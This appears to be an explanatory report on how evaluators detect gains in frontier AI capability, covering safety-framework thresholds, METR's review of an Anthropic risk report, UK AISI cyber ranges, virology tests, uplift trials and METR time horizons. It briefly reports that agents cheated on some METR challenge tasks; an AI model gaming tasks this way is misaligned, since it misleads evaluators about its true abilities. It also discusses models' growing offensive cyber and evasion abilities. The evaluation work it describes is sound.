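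The necessary margin depends on how fast models improve and how often the team tests them. Suppose experts associate the critical level with a score of 80% on a test, scores rise by five points a month, and the team runs a full assessment every four months. Scores could rise 20 points between assessments, so the team should set its alert at 60% or lower. If progress doubles to ten points a month, the team must either lower the alert to 40% or test every two months. Google DeepMind allows for both lowering the alert and testing more often.

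The margin is harder to set in practice because nobody knows exactly which score corresponds to the dangerous level. Testers also improve their methods after a model's release, so the model may later do things it could not do in the original test. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" for significant harms that fall short of severe. OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, also let it respond in stages. For self-improvement, it counts a model as Critical if either an AI agent outperforms human research scientists or a generation's worth of model progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator, since AI research would already have been moving at the faster pace for months before anyone could confirm it.

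### When teams retire a test

Teams usually retire a test when the leading models score near its maximum, and replace it with a harder version or a different task. The old test may still be useful for smaller models. If a new small model scores well below an older model that the developer judged safe without safeguards, the team may not need to test the small model further.

A test can also stop being useful because its result would no longer change a decision. Anthropic has committed to keeping its protections against its models helping people make known chemical and biological weapons, so another test showing that its newest model could give such help would change little. But a test of whether the model could replace a rare expert in developing new weapons could still lead to stronger protections.

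Leaked answers are another reason to drop a test. A team may also find that it tested the wrong bottleneck, for instance when an uplift trial shows that people fail at a different step. The Forum recommends using the results of realistic trials to check what scores on narrower tests mean.

A team should not simply drop a saturated test from its assessment. If it retires tests faster than it can write new ones, it may have to rely on weaker evidence, as Anthropic did when assessing automated research in early 2026.

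### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed with this conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

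Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

An employee who put the chance at 1% would have had to pick the same answer as one who put it at 49%, so the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low even if all 16 had picked that answer. Five of them first picked a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful on reflection.

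METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the respondents hard, but it noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. Following up only the high answers also biases the result downwards, because nobody would have found out if some of the other 11 had misread the question and answered too low.

Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR listed this as a significant problem in its original review, then removed the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

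The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey opened by saying it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge how AI affected their own work, and its timed trial with programmers supports that doubt.

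The argument had two gaps that better survey answers would not have fixed. Anthropic assumed that AI would automate AI research first, so it used that field as an early proxy for research in other fields. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted evidence. The report also looked only for full automation. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction, research could speed up enormously without being fully automated.

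METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. Its own tests indicated that the model could not do research in the key fields by itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had largely automated any of those fields. METR's confidentiality agreement let Anthropic veto publication of the review, but Anthropic removed nothing from the review.

Some of METR's recommendations would take almost no effort, such as adding an answer option for chances below 1% or letting people write in any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and tracking measures that might change earlier, such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

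Anthropic's July 2026 policy counts the threshold as met if AI dramatically speeds up progress, even if it doesn't replace every researcher. The company has also begun to publish a measure of how much of its research Claude leads, which Infobae reported as 26% since August. The measure is based on records of real work rather than employees' guesses about what a model could do. The next risk report came out in August, and Zvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that can request an outside review of the report had not done so.

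### Testing what is easy to grade

One criticism of OpenAI's second condition, that an ability be measurable, is that teams will tend to track work that a program can check, such as writing software that runs, and neglect work that takes judgement to assess, such as planning a long operation or anticipating an opponent. They could then miss a large gain in a model's judgement. They could also overestimate models' overall ability, because the work that is easiest to grade is also the easiest to train models on.

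METR has responded by adding tasks that require judgement. For its first report on risks across several companies, it gave AI agents eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight. The agents did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement than on long software projects whose results were easy to check. An evaluator who tested only the software projects would have overestimated the agents.

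Eight tasks can reveal a large weakness but are too few to measure a modest gain from one model to the next. Experts must also judge the results, and they may disagree. METR combined the challenges with six benchmarks, information from the companies about how they use agents, and public evidence of what agents have done.

OpenAI's research categories are a weaker answer to the criticism. They list hard-to-measure abilities and commit the company to working on tests for them. Until those tests exist, OpenAI could miss a gain in one of these abilities as easily as if that ability were not listed.

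### Surprises outside the list

Any list made in advance is also limited to what the people who wrote it thought of. Experts asked a few years ago to name the bottlenecks in an attack might not have considered a model that can operate a computer or look at a photograph of a failed experiment.

Developers can revisit their threat models when a new kind of ability appears. The Forum recommends asking experts which bottlenecks the new ability could remove. For example, the ability to interpret laboratory images might deserve more thorough testing than the ability to accept longer documents. This approach works only for abilities that someone has already noticed.

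Broad measures can give a more general warning of capability gains. The Forum notes that tests of general knowledge may pick up jumps that specialised tests miss, and that a sharp break from the usual progress between model generations is worth investigating. But like perplexity, these measures don't show which ability has changed, and a narrow gain may not move them.

Testing teams can also let specialists explore a model without a fixed set of questions. The EU code requires some of this open-ended testing, to look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's abilities. It can reveal things nobody set out to measure. For example, agents cheated on some of METR's challenge tasks, and METR learned something about their conduct as well as their skill. However, the results depend heavily on who explores the model, and a specialist in one field may not recognise an advance in another.

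Software can explore more widely. In 2025, Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune published Automated Capability Discovery, a method in which one language model invents tasks for another. The first model proposes a task and a way to score it, tests the other model, and uses the results to propose a new task. The method generated thousands of tasks, which the researchers grouped into dozens of areas where models succeeded or failed. In surveys, people mostly agreed with the automatic scores.

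A model's own abilities limit which tasks it can propose, and it may misjudge answers beyond those abilities, so automated discovery is least reliable for the expert skills that most concern safety teams. Because automated discovery searches so many areas, a team should also confirm any apparent gain with new questions written by specialists.

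## Purpose-built tests in cybersecurity and biology

A team that has chosen a subdomain can write a test for it alone, so that results from other subdomains do not dilute a gain there. The team can keep the items private, have specialists do the same tasks for comparison and, on long tasks, give credit for each completed step.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built tests like this in cybersecurity. It began by adapting public "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that these challenges were unrealistic, too simple, and gave little information about the monitoring that real defenders use. The institute therefore started to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out an entire attack.

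AISI still uses the smaller challenges to test single skills. According to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* later reported 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. These figures fit 105 attempts, or five at each of 21 challenges. If that is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded only three more times than Mythos Preview, which is well within the margin of error.

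### The Last Ones

The institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must reach protected data. The designers planted a route and divided it into 32 steps, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes these as forming nine milestones. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, and Anthropic has put the figure at "over 10 hours", but nobody appears to have timed an expert.

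Counting completed steps showed progress on the cyber range long before any model finished it. Folkerts and colleagues, who described the range in a 2026 paper, gave each model up to 10 million tokens per run. The average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. With up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. No run in that period completed every step, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown no change.

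Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten runs. The latest published averages, from July and August 2026, are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table combines these results with the institute's earlier ones. All the models had up to 100 million tokens per run.

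| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, mid-2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Ten runs per model are too few to say much about completion rates. If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were equally good and three of their 20 runs succeeded, all three successes would come from the same model about a fifth of the time. The Wilson interval for three successes in ten runs is 11% to 60%.

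The step counts also make the first completion look less sudden. *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May 2026, points out that Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best run. On that evidence, Mythos Preview got further on average and completed a test that its predecessor had nearly completed.

The average number of steps completed also has a weakness, because it counts all steps equally. If the steps were equally hard and every run ended at the first failure, models averaging 16, 17, 22 and 28.5 steps would complete about 21%, 25%, 46% and 80% of their runs. They actually completed 0%, 10%, 30% and 60–70%. Each shortfall could be due to chance, but all four models fell short, so the later steps are probably harder, or models do worse as a run gets longer. A gain of five steps near the end may therefore represent more progress than a gain of five near the beginning.

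GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that a stall like this could mean that the model lacked the skill for one particular step or that it could not keep a long plan going. It is difficult to tell which explanation is right. AISI also treats its ranges as weaker evidence than its smaller challenges when it compares models, because it has so few ranges.

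### What the indexes showed about Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a good test of the claim that broad scores hide narrow gains, because people measured it with both broad and narrow tests and disagreed about the result. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners, for defensive work, because of its cybersecurity capabilities. In the system card, which reports the company's tests of the model, Anthropic (2026) describes "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over Opus 4.6.

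Anthropic's evidence for a break in the general trend came from its own version of Epoch AI's index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the system card, explains the method. Anthropic plotted its models' scores against time, split the plot at one of the earlier models, fitted a straight line to each part and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on where the split fell. This wide range shows that the result depended heavily on a handful of recent models. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so it arrived about five months ahead of that trend.

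Critics replied that the model was close to trend on Epoch AI's public index. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, relied on a graph by the writer Ramez Naam. *How good is Mythos?* is more useful because it explains its calculation. It used Epoch's public code and the scores Anthropic had published to get an estimate of about 160.4, roughly one month ahead of trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing one programming benchmark with a better one and adding a few that Epoch leaves out raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead. Epoch's trend is 14 points a year, so one point equals a little under a month of progress, and changing the benchmarks moved the estimate by about as much as the model's original lead over the trend.

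Both sides could be right, because the two indexes measure different things. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with its own earlier models, and a company can exceed its own track record while its rivals are already at the same level. Anthropic's index also uses internal benchmarks, and too few of them overlap with public ones to compare scores directly. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the score less certain.

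The evidence is clearer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's separate cyber index put the model seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It put GPT-5.5 three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

An evaluator relying on the broad public index would therefore probably have missed the gain, since a model that seems one month ahead, and may not be ahead at all, gives no reason to check cybersecurity in particular. Anthropic's index would have prompted a closer look, but it didn't show where to look. The difference between the general and cyber indexes is not certain, because the top of the general range (3.7 months) slightly overlaps the bottom of the cyber range (3 months). The gain also wasn't confined to cybersecurity. Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, although it may have memorised some of the solutions.

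### Why the first cyber tests missed it too

Even purpose-built tests can miss a gain. *How good is Mythos?* pooled the cyber results available in May and found Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of trend, with GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. A month later, Epoch AI reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

The first was that evaluators had tested different versions of the model. Some early results came from an internal version about as good as GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, against three of ten for GPT-5.5. It also became the first model to complete the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs.

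The other reason was saturation. The sceptical analysis presented the CyberGym benchmark as its strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it, almost exactly on trend, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated. About 5% of its items describe the software flaw too vaguely for a fair attempt, and the instructions do not make clear that a model must use only the flaw it has been given, so a model that causes a crash through another flaw may get no credit. Newer, less saturated tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a wide gap between the two models.

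"Cyber skill" is an average of different abilities. Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's cyber index measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and in June 2026 no public test of it had room left for scores to rise, so Epoch AI looked at public records instead. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview.

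That alone does not prove a leap in capability, because Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a large advance in exploiting flaws. It was less sure about the advance in finding them, which may consist mostly of fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

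Kimi K3's results differed widely between two cyber tests. On The Last Ones, it averaged one step more than Opus 4.6 and once finished the whole range. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 flaws, it scored 32% but never reached the most serious level. The leading models reached that level on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

### A hardened network

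By the summer of 2026, The Last Ones also had little room left to show further gains, because the leading American models completed all but three or four of its steps on average. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no planted attack route. It expected no model released in 2026 to get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

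In December the institute announced that two models had solved the hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The tests of single skills had given much less sign of this change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on small challenges. Scores rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws. The older model was already near the maximum, which left little room for improvement. An evaluator who had only these scores would have expected a modest improvement, not a change from no successes to no failures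 on a whole network.

However, Zero Energy provides less detail than the older range. It has no planted route, and therefore no fixed list of steps to credit, so the result doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding. The success rate doesn't distinguish the two Astra models either, since both are at 100%, but their time and cost differed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

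The models also had some help from a mistake in the set-up, which let them reach internal systems that the designers had meant to be inaccessible at the start. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of the standard Windows protections did not work in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.

The most important omission was human defenders. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, and The Last Ones had neither automated protection nor human defenders. A model therefore didn't need to be stealthy. The deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result was no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major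 Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Irregular's tests give some support to that caveat. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and its predecessor 51%, so the skill most needed against a defended network had hardly changed. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the institute's description of Zero Energy as hardened, unless the two organisations use the word differently. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders to such tests. Until somebody does, the ranges are good evidence that models have become better at attacking networks, but poor evidence of how often they would succeed against a company whose security staff are responding to the attack.

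### Virology questions and an expert baseline

Biology tests need a different design, because a program can check whether a model has broken into a computer but not whether its advice would fix a failed experiment. The best-known biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025. It has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, many with a photograph or chart. Dozens of virologists wrote and reviewed the questions to test practical knowledge that people learn in the laboratory and seldom write down.

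Each question offers several statements, and a correct answer must select all the true ones and no false ones. This makes scores look low. Someone who judged each of five statements correctly 74% of the time would get the whole question right only 22% of the time.

Götting and colleagues tested virologists on questions matched to their own specialities. The virologists could use the internet and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and it outscored 94% of the virologists on their own sets of questions.

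A general science benchmark could not have supported that comparison. It might have shown that o3 scored a few points higher than its predecessor in biology, but a few points have no obvious meaning, unlike a score higher than most virologists' on virology questions. The result is also harder to dismiss because the experts had internet access and were tested in their own fields. Later British tests produced similar results. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, said at the end of 2025 that models were outperforming researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge.

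### Trials at the bench

Finding out whether such a model helps a beginner do the work requires a separate test, called an uplift trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes one of the largest such trials in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled a sequence of virology work. The investigators did not know who was in which group.

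Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models made no apparent difference, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a large effect. With groups of this size, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the success rate with AI had reached about 22%, more than three times the rate without it.

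By contrast, the group with AI did slightly better on the smaller tasks, leading on four of the five. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% (p = 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a very substantial help.

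The researchers also measured how far participants got in each task, much as the institute counts steps on its cyber range. Participants with AI tended to get further. The estimated probability that AI helped them get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is the most suggestive result in the trial, but it comes from a secondary analysis and should not outweigh the main result.

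Computer-based trials have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate on written and computational biology problems as beginners with only the internet. The 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, which would mean no effect. The models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not using the models' full capability.

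Several things could explain why the advantage shrinks at the bench. The virology questions include a clear description of the problem and often the right photograph. A beginner has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them, and may never ask the question the model could answer. Beginners can also make mistakes when following good advice, such as touching the wrong surface even after the model has explained how to avoid contaminating a sample. And a beginner must complete a series of tasks, so help with one may not change the final result.

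The two kinds of evidence are therefore compatible. Models had clearly gained biological knowledge by mid-2025, but the trial leaves uncertain how much that gain would help a beginner get results in the laboratory. The British government goes further in its summary, stating that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. The trial of 153 people cannot support a claim that strong. It also tested only the models of mid-2025, and because such trials take months to run and publish, developers will always have replaced the tested models by the time the results appear.

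### When experts dispute the answers

Expert-written tests depend on the experts being right. Humanity's Last Exam is a very hard general test with many scientific questions. *How good is Mythos?* cites a finding that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions have answers that conflict with published research. If the published research is right in every case, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 71% on those questions, and a model could score higher only by repeating some of the test's mistakes.

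Nobody has reported a problem of that size in the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions went through expert review. But specialists averaged 22% on questions chosen for their own fields. The questions may be extremely hard, or some specialists may have good reasons to disagree with the answer key. Such disagreement is likely in troubleshooting, because laboratories have different habits and more than one thing can ruin an experiment. A model that had learned the majority view from the literature could then outscore a virologist whose own experience suggested a different answer. Showing the experts the official answers afterwards and counting how many they still reject would help distinguish between these explanations.

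## Measuring gains by how long a task takes people

Scores on a cyber range and a virology test have no common unit, so they can't show which kind of work a model has improved at more. METR uses human working time as a common unit. It finds out how long each of its tasks takes a skilled person, then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model should complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

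METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), using 170 tasks, and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's estimates: 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model), 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

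### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
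2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter measure.

The curve can be written as

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a task takes people, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula comes from item response theory, but it uses human time instead of a difficulty estimated from the models' own results. The horizon is therefore measured in a unit people understand, unlike a capability index. It remains a matter of judgement whether going from one minute to two is as large an advance as going from eight hours to 16.

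The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can keep working. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

A model with a two-hour horizon can be reliable on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only tasks where trying again would have helped.

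Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, so a gain in virology would not affect the result. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons were growing exponentially in other domains too, but in some they were still only seconds or minutes long.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has 90 tasks, of which 30 take people half an hour, 30 take two hours and 30 take eight hours. An old model and a new one each try every task once.

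| Human time | Tasks | Old model succeeds | New model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 30 | 24 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| 2 hours | 30 | 15 (50%) | 20 (67%) |
| 8 hours | 30 | 6 (20%) | 15 (50%) |

The curve fits the old model's results exactly when h is two hours and b is 1, and the new model's when h is eight hours and b is 0.5. The 50% horizon has quadrupled, but the 80% horizon is 30 minutes for both, so the new model is much better at long tasks and no more reliable on half-hour ones.

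A different improvement would show up mainly in the 80% horizon. If the new model had instead completed 28 of the half-hour tasks and matched the old model's count on longer tasks, its 80% horizon would have risen from 30 minutes to about 54 minutes. Its 50% horizon would have risen only from two hours to about two and a half.

### Claude Opus 4.5 at two success rates

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, resembled the new model in the table. Its 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes was the longest METR had recorded, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Shortly before, METR had estimated 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes.

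Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was hardly better than those of older models. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives 80% horizons of 25 minutes for GPT-5 and 20 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4. But Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was more than double GPT-5's, which was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The curves that pass through these published figures show that the gain was on long tasks. On eight-hour tasks, they give Opus 4.5 a 43% chance of success and GPT-5 a 26% chance. On five-minute tasks, they give Opus 4.5 a 91% chance and GPT-5 a 94% chance. Someone using GPT-5 had a good reason to switch to Opus 4.5 for help with a day's work if they could check the result, but no reason to switch for short, routine jobs.

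The method may also explain part of the difference between the two horizons. It fits one slope to the whole range of tasks, so a few odd failures on very short tasks flatten the curve everywhere. This lowers the predicted success rate on short tasks and can raise it on long ones. An evaluator should therefore check the success rates for short, medium and long tasks before deciding what kind of gain a model has made.

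The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. Opus 4.5's horizon went from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times, although neither model had changed.

### Near the top of the test

METR can estimate a horizon well only if the test includes tasks the model can do and longer tasks it can't. Suppose a model in the invented test completes 27 of the two-hour tasks and 24 of the eight-hour ones. A curve fitted to these results puts the model's 50% horizon at about 86 hours, more than ten times the length of the longest task. One more failure on the eight-hour tasks would lower the estimate to 41 hours, and one more success would raise it to 356.

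In February 2026, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit. David Rein of METR also warned that the estimate was very noisy. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models, but that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact.

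Even so, a paired comparison on the same tasks could show that one model is better than another when neither horizon is known precisely.

In May, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. The 80% horizon is more useful for a model this strong because it is shorter, and METR still has many tasks of that length. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours. Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes five months earlier, on the older set of tasks. Even allowing for the change of tasks, that looks like a large gain in dependability, which the 50% horizon could no longer measure.

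### Objections to the tasks and the human times

Nathan Witkin, one of the measure's harshest critics, thinks it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. He makes three main objections in *Against the METR graph*.

The first criticism is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program can score all of them, few penalize a single mistake, and none involves working with or against other agents. METR acknowledged these differences in its original paper and rated the tasks by how "messy" they were. On the messier half, no model that METR had tested by then succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

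METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that models do worse on messier ones. It also reports that models score substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. The horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much of a job a model can take over. It could still detect a gain from one model to the next if the gain affects clean tasks.

Witkin's second objection is that models may have seen some of the answers. He identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR had taken from its main collection, HCAST. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. This could inflate every model's horizon. It would create a false gain between two models only if the newer one had memorised more answers, which is plausible because newer models train on more recent data.

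Witkin's third objection concerns the people METR timed. The original study used 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, mostly by people from the professional networks of METR's staff. METR also paid them by the hour, which he says rewarded working slowly.

The incentive is less clear than that, because METR also paid bonuses. Everyone who succeeded got half the hourly rate for the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person got an additional bonus at the full rate for that same average time. Suppose the average is two hours and the rate is $100. The fastest person, finishing in one hour, earns $400, and someone who succeeds in four hours earns $500. Working slowly pays more per task but much less per hour, so the incentive depends on whether the person has other paid work.

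METR answers that the people it timed were skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. It agrees that its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project, and recommends treating a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

If METR's times are all too long by the same factor, comparisons between models still hold. Halving every human time in the worked example would cut the two models' 50% horizons to one hour and four hours, but the new model's horizon would still be four times as long.

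*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November 2026, supports this. It varied the human times in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves changed more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out of its averages, raised them by 28% to 47%.

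METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for and that might change the trend. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the newest models' horizons would be too short compared with older models' horizons. The newest models' results also depend most on long tasks, for which METR has the fewest human times. In the January 2026 version, people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

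### The 50% bar

Gary Marcus admires how carefully METR built its tasks but rejects its measure. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he objects to rating a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and to judging a model by the length of task it gets right only half the time. He adds that METR's blog and social media posts left out caveats that were in its technical report.

Human time is an imperfect guide to what a model finds hard. Humanity's First Exam consists of questions that people answer easily and some models still get wrong. GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others. A horizon averages over these differences, so it can hide a narrow gain just as a benchmark score does.

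METR defends the 50% bar by saying that it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately without many more tasks. Those tasks would have to be very short, and faults in the test would matter much more. If one task in 50 had a broken scoring program, even a perfect model would succeed only 98% of the time. METR also says that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. The results for Opus 4.5 are compatible with this, because a trend covers many releases and a single model can improve at one success rate without improving at the other. Evaluators looking for a gain in one new model should report both the 50% and 80% horizons.

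### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models were improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research and that their progress was becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

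In January 2026, METR estimated the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, both much shorter than the original estimate of seven months.

METR also tested work that requires judgement and bears on whether AI could automate AI research. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

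Models had still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is something less demanding, such as basic competence. If so, an evaluator who counted only useful designs would have recorded zero both times and missed the improvement.

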